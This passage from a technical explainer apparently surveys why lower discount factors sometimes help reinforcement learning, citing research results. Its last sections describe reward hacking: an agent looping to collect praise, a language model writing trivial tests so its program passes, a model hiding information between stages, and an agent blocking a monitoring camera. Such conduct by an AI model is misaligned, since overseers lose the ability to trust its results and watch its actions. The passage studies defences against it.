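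With the evaluation factor of 0.99, the operator estimates the value of A as 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or 33.6, and that of B as 45.2, and so buys B. The true value of A is 50.3, so buying B loses about 5 units of value. If the operator plans with 0.9 instead, the estimates are 8.47 for A and 8.26 for B, and the operator buys A.

The lower factor works here because it gives less weight to the failure rates, which the records measure badly, and more to the rewards, which the operator knows. But if A really did fail twice as often as B, planning with 0.9 would still pick A and lose 11.7 units.

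At γ = 0.9, the one-percentage-point error in A's failure rate lowers its estimated value by 0.7 units. At γ = 0.99, it lowers the value by 16.7 units, about 24 times as much, although the effective horizon is only ten times as long. A longer horizon raises the value that a failure would destroy and repeats the error over more steps, so in the worst case the effect of errors in transition probabilities on the estimated value grows with the square of the horizon.

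### A bound with two terms

Jiang and colleagues express this trade-off as a formula. They consider a system that estimates the transition probabilities from data, treats the estimates as exact and finds the best policy for the training factor. Its loss is the difference in value between the truly best policy and the one it found, both measured at the evaluation factor, in the state where that difference is largest.

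Let H be the effective horizon of the evaluation factor and h that of the training factor. With a little algebra, their bound becomes

loss ≤ R × [(H − h) + 2h² × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n))]

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at the training factor. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ and assumes that rewards are known and never negative. A second version covers unknown rewards.

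The first term, H − h, is the loss from short-sightedness, which is zero when the two discount factors are equal. The second is the loss from estimation error, which grows with h² but shrinks as data accumulate.

The table applies the bound to a problem with ten states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and an evaluation factor of 0.99. It uses δ = 5% and, for simplicity, counts all 1,024 policies at every training factor.

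| Observations of each action in each state | Training factor with the lowest bound | Bound at that factor | Bound at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.670 | 98.5 | 1,650 |
| 10,000 | 0.896 | 95.2 | 522 |
| 100,000 | 0.967 | 84.8 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.990 | 52.1 | 52.2 |

The best horizon grows with the square root of the amount of data, so looking ten times further ahead requires 100 times as many observations. The numbers are of little practical use. No policy in this problem can lose more than 100 units, so a bound of 98.5 rules out almost nothing, and a bound of 1,650 rules out nothing. A real system needs far less data than the table implies, and the formula is unsuitable for picking a discount factor.

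Another way to understand the result is through Π, the number of policies that could be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so a system that knows the rewards has just one candidate policy, unless there are ties. Π grows as γ rises, and in the ten-state problem it eventually reaches at least 256. With more candidates, there is a greater chance of overfitting, where a policy looks good only because of accidents in the data.

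To prove that a higher γ never removes a candidate policy, Jiang and colleagues slow the system down. Suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 for some transition probabilities. Now suppose the system stays in its current state 91% of the time, whatever action it takes, and otherwise moves as before. At γ = 0.99, every policy in the slowed system has ten times its value at γ = 0.9 in the original, so the same policy is still optimal.

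### Does the best factor rise with data?

To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten states. For every problem they simulated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps. They then trained policies with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and scored them all using a factor of 0.99.

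The best training factor rose with the amount of data, on average and in almost every problem. But even with 50 runs, it averaged only about 0.6. In a similar test, the policy's score on the estimated model kept improving as γ rose, while its score on the true problem improved and then got worse, which is the pattern expected from overfitting.

A low discount factor works well in these problems because the states are so well connected that the system is never far from a good reward, and no decision depends on a long delay. In the corridor problem from earlier, by contrast, a system with γ = 0.6 wouldn't walk ten steps unless the far reward was at least 165 times the near one. More data wouldn't change that, because it results from the discount factor rather than estimation error.

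A designer can choose the training factor by cross-validation, a standard check for overfitting. Jiang and colleagues split each data set into three parts. For each candidate factor, they found a policy using two parts, scored it with a discount factor of 0.99 on a model built from the third, and rotated the parts. At every data size, the factor with the best average score gave a loss close to that of the best fixed factor, though no single fixed factor did well at all sizes. However, a model built from a small sample contains less randomness than the real problem, which can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

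The same pattern appeared when computing was limited rather than data. On RockSample, a standard planning problem, a program simulated possible futures before each move. With 5,000 simulations per move, it did best when each simulation looked only a few steps ahead. The best depth increased with 20,000 simulations and again with 100,000.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested neural networks on simulated robots. They used TD3, one of the algorithms in Wan and colleagues' experiments, but limited it to at most 200,000 steps of experience. They trained each version 20 times and scored it by its total undiscounted reward over 1,000 new episodes. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the best discount factor after 100,000 steps was 0.8. After 200,000 steps, factors of around 0.99 were generally best across the robots.

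The evidence therefore supports a rising discount factor, but in Wan and colleagues' much longer runs, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 still made most results worse. With neural networks, some of the difficulty of a long horizon evidently comes from the learning algorithm, and more data may not remove that difficulty.

### A low factor as a penalty

Amit and colleagues also show what a lower factor does inside a common learning rule. The rule changes the estimated value V(s) in proportion to the error δ from the previous section:

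r + γV(s′) − V(s)

They prove that using this rule with a training factor γ is equivalent to using the evaluation factor γₑ with three changes:

- Multiply the rewards by γₑ/γ.
- Multiply the learning rate by γ/γₑ.
- Add a penalty of λV(s)², where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ).

Both versions produce the same sequence of estimates. With an evaluation factor of 0.99, λ is 0.05 if the training factor is 0.9 and 0.49 if the training factor is 0.5. The penalty pulls every estimate towards zero, which limits the damage from a few observations that happen to be unusually good or bad.

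L2 regularization is a standard machine learning penalty of this kind, but it acts on a network's parameters instead of its outputs. Amit and colleagues found that the two worked about equally well on 1,000 random grid problems with 16 squares. Both helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the system moved slowly between different parts of the grid. On the simulated robots, neither was consistently better. A designer who lowers γ only to steady the estimates can therefore try L2 regularization first and keep the longer horizon.

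The equivalence also reveals a flaw. The learning rule applies the penalty each time the system visits a state, so it has more effect on states that the system visits often. Those states have the most data, and their estimates need the least correction.

### Smoothing in the wrong places

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, find the same flaw in systems that plan with an estimated model. Suppose the evaluation factor is γ and the training factor is γₚ. They prove that planning with γₚ gives the same policy as planning with γ in an altered model. In the altered model, at each step the system has a probability

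ε = (γ − γₚ)/γ

of jumping to a random state, chosen in the same way whatever the system just did. Such a jump is worth the same after every action, so it can't affect which action is best. Actions matter only when there is no jump, which reduces the weight of their consequences to (1 − ε)γ, or γₚ.

In other words, a low factor smooths the model by mixing each estimated probability with a fixed guess. Bayesian statistics does the same with a "prior", which works like a number of imaginary observations added to the real ones. Ordinarily that number is fixed, so the guess matters less as real data accumulate. With a lower discount factor, the number of imaginary observations is instead

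real observations × (γ − γₚ)/γₚ

For γ = 0.99 and γₚ = 0.9, the number of imaginary observations is a tenth of the number of real ones. An action the system has tried ten times gets one imaginary observation, and an action tried 1,000 times gets 100. The guess makes up 9% of the estimate in both cases. With a fixed prior of ten imaginary observations, it would make up 50% of the first estimate and 1% of the second.

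Rathnam and colleagues compared the two kinds of smoothing on three small tasks, using 5,000 data sets for each. One was the random problem from Jiang and colleagues' experiments, where a low factor was already known to help. The fixed prior lost clearly less than the low factor on that task and on River Swim, in which a swimmer can drift to a small reward or swim against the current towards a larger one. On the third task, a 16-square grid, the two methods performed similarly.

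They also derive a separate amount of smoothing for each action in each state, chosen to minimise the expected error in the estimated probabilities. If an action leads to five of ten states with equal probability, the formula gives eight imaginary observations, however many real ones there are. If the outcome is certain, it gives none.

This formula also predicts how the training factor should change with the amount of data. If the system has n observations of every action in every state, eight imaginary observations are equivalent to a training factor of 0.99 × n/(n + 8). The factor is 0.55 for ten observations, 0.92 for 100 and 0.98 for 1,000. These figures are much more plausible than those from the worst-case bound, though the formula minimises errors in probabilities rather than the loss of reward.

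Counts are rarely equal in real data, and when they differ, no single discount factor can reproduce this kind of smoothing. On a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, the separate amounts needed no tuning to come close to the lowest loss achieved by either a low discount factor or a fixed prior. Both of those simpler methods did much worse when their settings were badly chosen. A version of the method for systems that learn values directly, without a model, performed poorly.

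Rathnam and colleagues note that researchers in mobile health, medicine and education often plan with a reduced discount factor, or even with γ = 0, because they have little data. Their results suggest that such projects could often do better by smoothing only the estimates based on little data.

### Tetris and imperfect value functions

A low factor can also help a system with plenty of data if its value function is too simple to represent the true values. The best-known example is the Tetris program in Petrik and Scherrer's *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*. In Tetris, a player scores by fitting falling pieces together to complete lines. The program judged each position by a standard set of board features.

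A line is worth the same whenever the player completes it, so the natural evaluation factor is 1. The program completed about 4,000 lines per game when trained with γ = 1, and more than 20,000 when trained with γ between 0.84 and 0.88. Each result is an average over ten training runs and 100 games per run. The best earlier programs of this type had completed about 6,000 lines.

In Tetris, a discount factor of 0.84 to 0.88 has an effective horizon of only six to eight pieces, yet a game of 20,000 lines takes about 50,000 pieces. The short horizon probably does little harm because a tidy board is good for both the next few lines and the rest of the game. In the corridor problem, by contrast, the best action for the next few steps is wrong for everything after them.

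Petrik and Scherrer first considered whether standard error bounds explain why a lower γ can do better. If each round of calculation introduces an error of a given relative size into the value function, the usual bound on the final loss grows with the cube of the effective horizon, so lowering γ shrinks the bound quickly. But they also show that such bounds can be very loose. In one example with γ = 0.999, the bound is 1,000 times the true error.

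Their preferred explanation is that Tetris rewards are sparse. The board is ten squares wide and each piece fills four, so a line takes 2.5 pieces on average. The value function can be wrong after every piece, but rewards arrive only every few pieces, so lowering γ should remove more error than reward. The mathematics supports this only weakly. In their example with an evaluation factor of 0.99, the argument predicts a gain only if the relative error is at least 0.4. That is a large error, since guessing the same middling value for every position would give an error of at most 0.5.

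The experiment is still strong evidence that a lower factor can help, since the difference is fivefold and the scoring is undiscounted. It doesn't show that the best factor rises with data. More games can't make up for features that leave out something important. Better features might allow a higher factor.

### Seeing only part of the state

Many real systems can't observe their full state, so they can't tell some situations apart. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, study how this affects the discount factor. They generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, then merged the states into eight, six, four, two and one group. The system could observe only its current group.

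For each version, γ was lowered from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the optimal policy changed. With larger groups, the policy tended to change at a lower γ. With a single group, even γ = 0 gave the same optimal policy as γ = 1, because the system then receives the same observation whatever it does, so it can't prepare for a better situation and then make use of it.

A lower threshold means only that a low factor is sufficient. With unlimited data, a high factor would find the same policy. The lower threshold matters when there is estimation error, because raising the factor above it lengthens the horizon, which adds error and brings no benefit. These problems were also easy, since even with all ten states visible and γ = 0, the average loss was only a few per cent.

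Lefebvre and Durand then ran a more realistic test, training PPO to balance a pole on a cart with noise added to its measurements. They used five discount factors between 0 and 0.98 and three levels of noise, trained ten systems for each combination, and tested each system on 100 new episodes. Without noise, 0.98 gave the best results. With moderate noise, some lower factors did better, and with heavy noise, none of the factors worked.

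This is a small test of one task, and lowering γ isn't the only remedy for poor measurements. A system that remembers earlier measurements can often use them to work out what the latest one leaves uncertain, and it might then benefit from a long horizon again.

### Why low factors often fail with neural networks

A discount factor of 0.99 is common despite these advantages of low factors. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) argue in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* that low factors cause a separate problem for systems with function approximation, even when the optimal policy at the low factor is the right one.

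One experiment used a chain of 50 states with a reward at the left end and a penalty at the right. Going left is optimal in every state at any discount factor. A system that stored a separate value for each state learned this at every discount factor tested. When neighbouring states shared parameters, performance collapsed at discount factors below some threshold, and the threshold rose as more states shared each parameter.

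Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that a low factor does badly because the differences in value between the two actions are too unequal, rather than too small. Multiplying all the rewards by 100, which makes every difference 100 times as large, hardly changed the results. Neither did adding 100 to every value, which makes the differences much smaller relative to the values.

Suppose a simplified chain has no randomness and its only reward is 1 at the left end. A system that is d steps away gets γ^(d−1) if it goes left, or γ^(d+1) if it first takes one step right and then turns back. At γ = 0.8, the difference between the two is 0.36 for a system next to the reward but only 0.00005 for one that is 40 steps further away. A network trained to reduce its average error will mostly fit the large values near the reward, and an error that is harmless there can completely hide the difference further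 away.

Their remedy is to learn the logarithm of the value. In the simplified chain, the difference between the logarithms is −2 ln(γ), or about 0.45, at every distance from the reward. The full method adds a small constant to the value before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It also handles positive and negative rewards separately and does part of its averaging on the ordinary scale, because the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. With these changes, the system learned to go left at every discount factor tested.

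Van Seijen and colleagues then added the method to DQN and tested it on 55 Atari games. They used six of the games to search for the best factor between 0.84 and 0.99, and found 0.99 for ordinary DQN (an effective horizon of 100 steps) and 0.96 for the new version (25 steps). They report strong results at 0.96 but doubt that the shorter horizon was the only cause. Much lower factors, such as 0.1 and 0.5, did not improve performance. The Atari results show that the method is practical, but the chain experiment is better evidence for their explanation because it isolates the cause.

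The logarithm doesn't change which policy is optimal at a given factor, so a system that uses it is just as short-sighted as before. It helps only where a low factor already leads to good behaviour. Van Seijen and colleagues give an example where a system has 12 steps to collect a large object and a small one. Under the optimal policy at a high factor, the system heads for the large object first and runs out of time before reaching the small one. At a low factor, it collects the small object on the way and gets both. Telling the system how much time is left would also solve this problem without a lower factor.

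### Raising the factor during training

If the best factor rises with experience, a system can start with a low factor and raise it during training. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with DQN. Gradually raising γ to its final value significantly reduced the number of learning steps. When they also varied the learning rate, the system outperformed the original DQN in several experiments. They connect the improvement to the instability of neural networks that learn from their own value estimates. They also warn that the system can get stuck in a mediocre policy.

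Amit and colleagues trace the idea to work by Prokhorov and Wunsch in 1997, before deep learning. OpenAI Five used it on a large scale, and the staged method for unstable machines follows the same pattern.

A schedule avoids the main danger of training with a low discount factor, because the final policy comes from a high one. But a system that has learned to stay at a nearby reward may still rarely visit the distant one, and if it never collects data there, raising γ later makes no difference. The designer therefore has to make sure the system keeps exploring.

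Other methods use both low and high discount factors. Amit and colleagues mention work by Romoff and colleagues and by Sherstan and colleagues in which a system learns a series of value functions with increasing discount factors, using those with shorter horizons to help learn those with longer horizons. Other work uses a low discount factor inside an algorithm that still converges to the solution for the original, higher factor.

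### Trainers who praise too much

If the reward is wrong, more data doesn't help, and a system that maximises the total reward more effectively may do the task worse.

Knox and Stone found that a lower discount factor can do better in systems that learn from a human trainer's praise and criticism. People tend to give more praise than criticism, so in a task that ends when the system reaches a goal, a far-sighted system can gain by never finishing. Knox and Stone call a loop of behaviour that earns more praise than criticism a "positive circuit".

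Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for each step towards a door and −0.5 for each step away from it. The session ends when the robot goes through the door. One step from the door, the robot can finish and receive 1. Or it can step back and forth forever, which is worth

(−0.5 + γ)/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.7 this is 0.39, so the robot finishes. At γ = 0.9 it is 2.1 and at γ = 0.99 it is 24.6, so the robot stays in the room. The robot finishes only if γ is below about 0.823. A bonus for finishing doesn't necessarily help. If the last step earns 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises only to 0.976, so the robot still stays at γ = 0.99.

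Knox and Stone tested this by having people train a simulated agent to reach a goal in a small grid, with discount factors ranging from 0 to 1. Agents with high factors reached the goal less reliably than those with low factors, consistent with the argument. This helps explain why earlier researchers had chosen to discount human rewards so heavily.

Knox and Stone then changed the task so that it never ended. When the agent reached the goal, it went back to the start. In the door example, a robot that keeps going through the door earns close to 1 per step in this version, while one that steps back and forth earns 0.25. Going through the door is now optimal at every discount factor. In the experiments, far-sighted agents learned the continuing version successfully. They also seemed to learn more about the task as a whole, because a far-sighted agent can work out a new route to a state that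 its trainer has praised, while a short-sighted one only learns which actions earned praise.

The low discount factor therefore made up for a flawed reward, but correcting how the task ended was better because it removed the reason to avoid the goal and kept the benefits of taking later rewards into account.

### Foresight from an overseer

Designers can't always correct the reward, because they may not know how a system will exploit it. Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), propose a short horizon as a safeguard for such cases. The safeguard is against plans in which an early step earns nothing improper by itself but lets the system collect an undeserved reward later.

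With ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns any early step that leads to a high reward. MONA trains each action only on its own immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be in the long run. The overseer makes this judgement without waiting to see how much reward follows.

Suppose a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning a reward of 1 if the program passes. The program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. An overseer also scores the tests when the model writes them, giving 0.7 to thorough ones and 0.5 to trivial ones. Without discounting, the expected total reward is 1.3 for thorough tests and 1.5 for trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the choice of tests depends only on the overseer's scores, so the model learns to write thorough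 ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise trivial tests as cheating, as long as it scores thorough ones higher.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. The first was a programming task of this kind. In the second, a language model assessed loan applications in two stages and could use the text from the first stage to pass hidden information to the second. In the third, a simple simulation, an agent moved boxes in view of a camera and could earn extra reward by blocking that view. In each setting, ordinary training produced the multi-step exploit and MONA avoided it. The researchers built these small settings to contain an exploit, so the results show that the method can work, but not how often it would be needed or how well it would work in a large system.

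A system trained with MONA can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't see its merit, even if the strategy would have earned a high reward. The method also doesn't prevent exploits that fit within a single step, so the designer has to decide how much counts as one step. A person or another model also has to judge the long-term merit of each action.

Lowering γ alone would be a poor safeguard, because a short-sighted system ignores delayed harm as well as delayed reward. At γ = 0, for example, the operator in the first section never repairs the pump.

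The overseer can supply the foresight that the system lacks. At γ = 0.9, having the pump working an hour from now is worth 12.3 units more today than having it broken. If the overseer adds this amount to the reward for a repair, it outweighs the repair's penalty of 5 units, and even a system with γ = 0 repairs the pump. In general, if the overseer's forecast equals the discounted value of what follows, choosing the action with the highest immediate reward gives exactly the far-sighted policy. The immediate reward is then calculated with the same equation that defines the value function, with the overseer's forecast in place of the learned value of the next state.

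MONA depends on how well the overseer forecasts the later effects of an action. If the overseer doesn't realise that a broken pump stays broken, the system never learns to repair it. An ordinary learner would eventually learn from the lost income that this was a mistake, but under MONA no later reward corrects the earlier choice. MONA makes sense when the system is more likely to fake later rewards than the overseer is to misjudge the next step. For a pump whose earnings are easy to measure and hard to fake, the ordinary reward with a high discount factor is safer.
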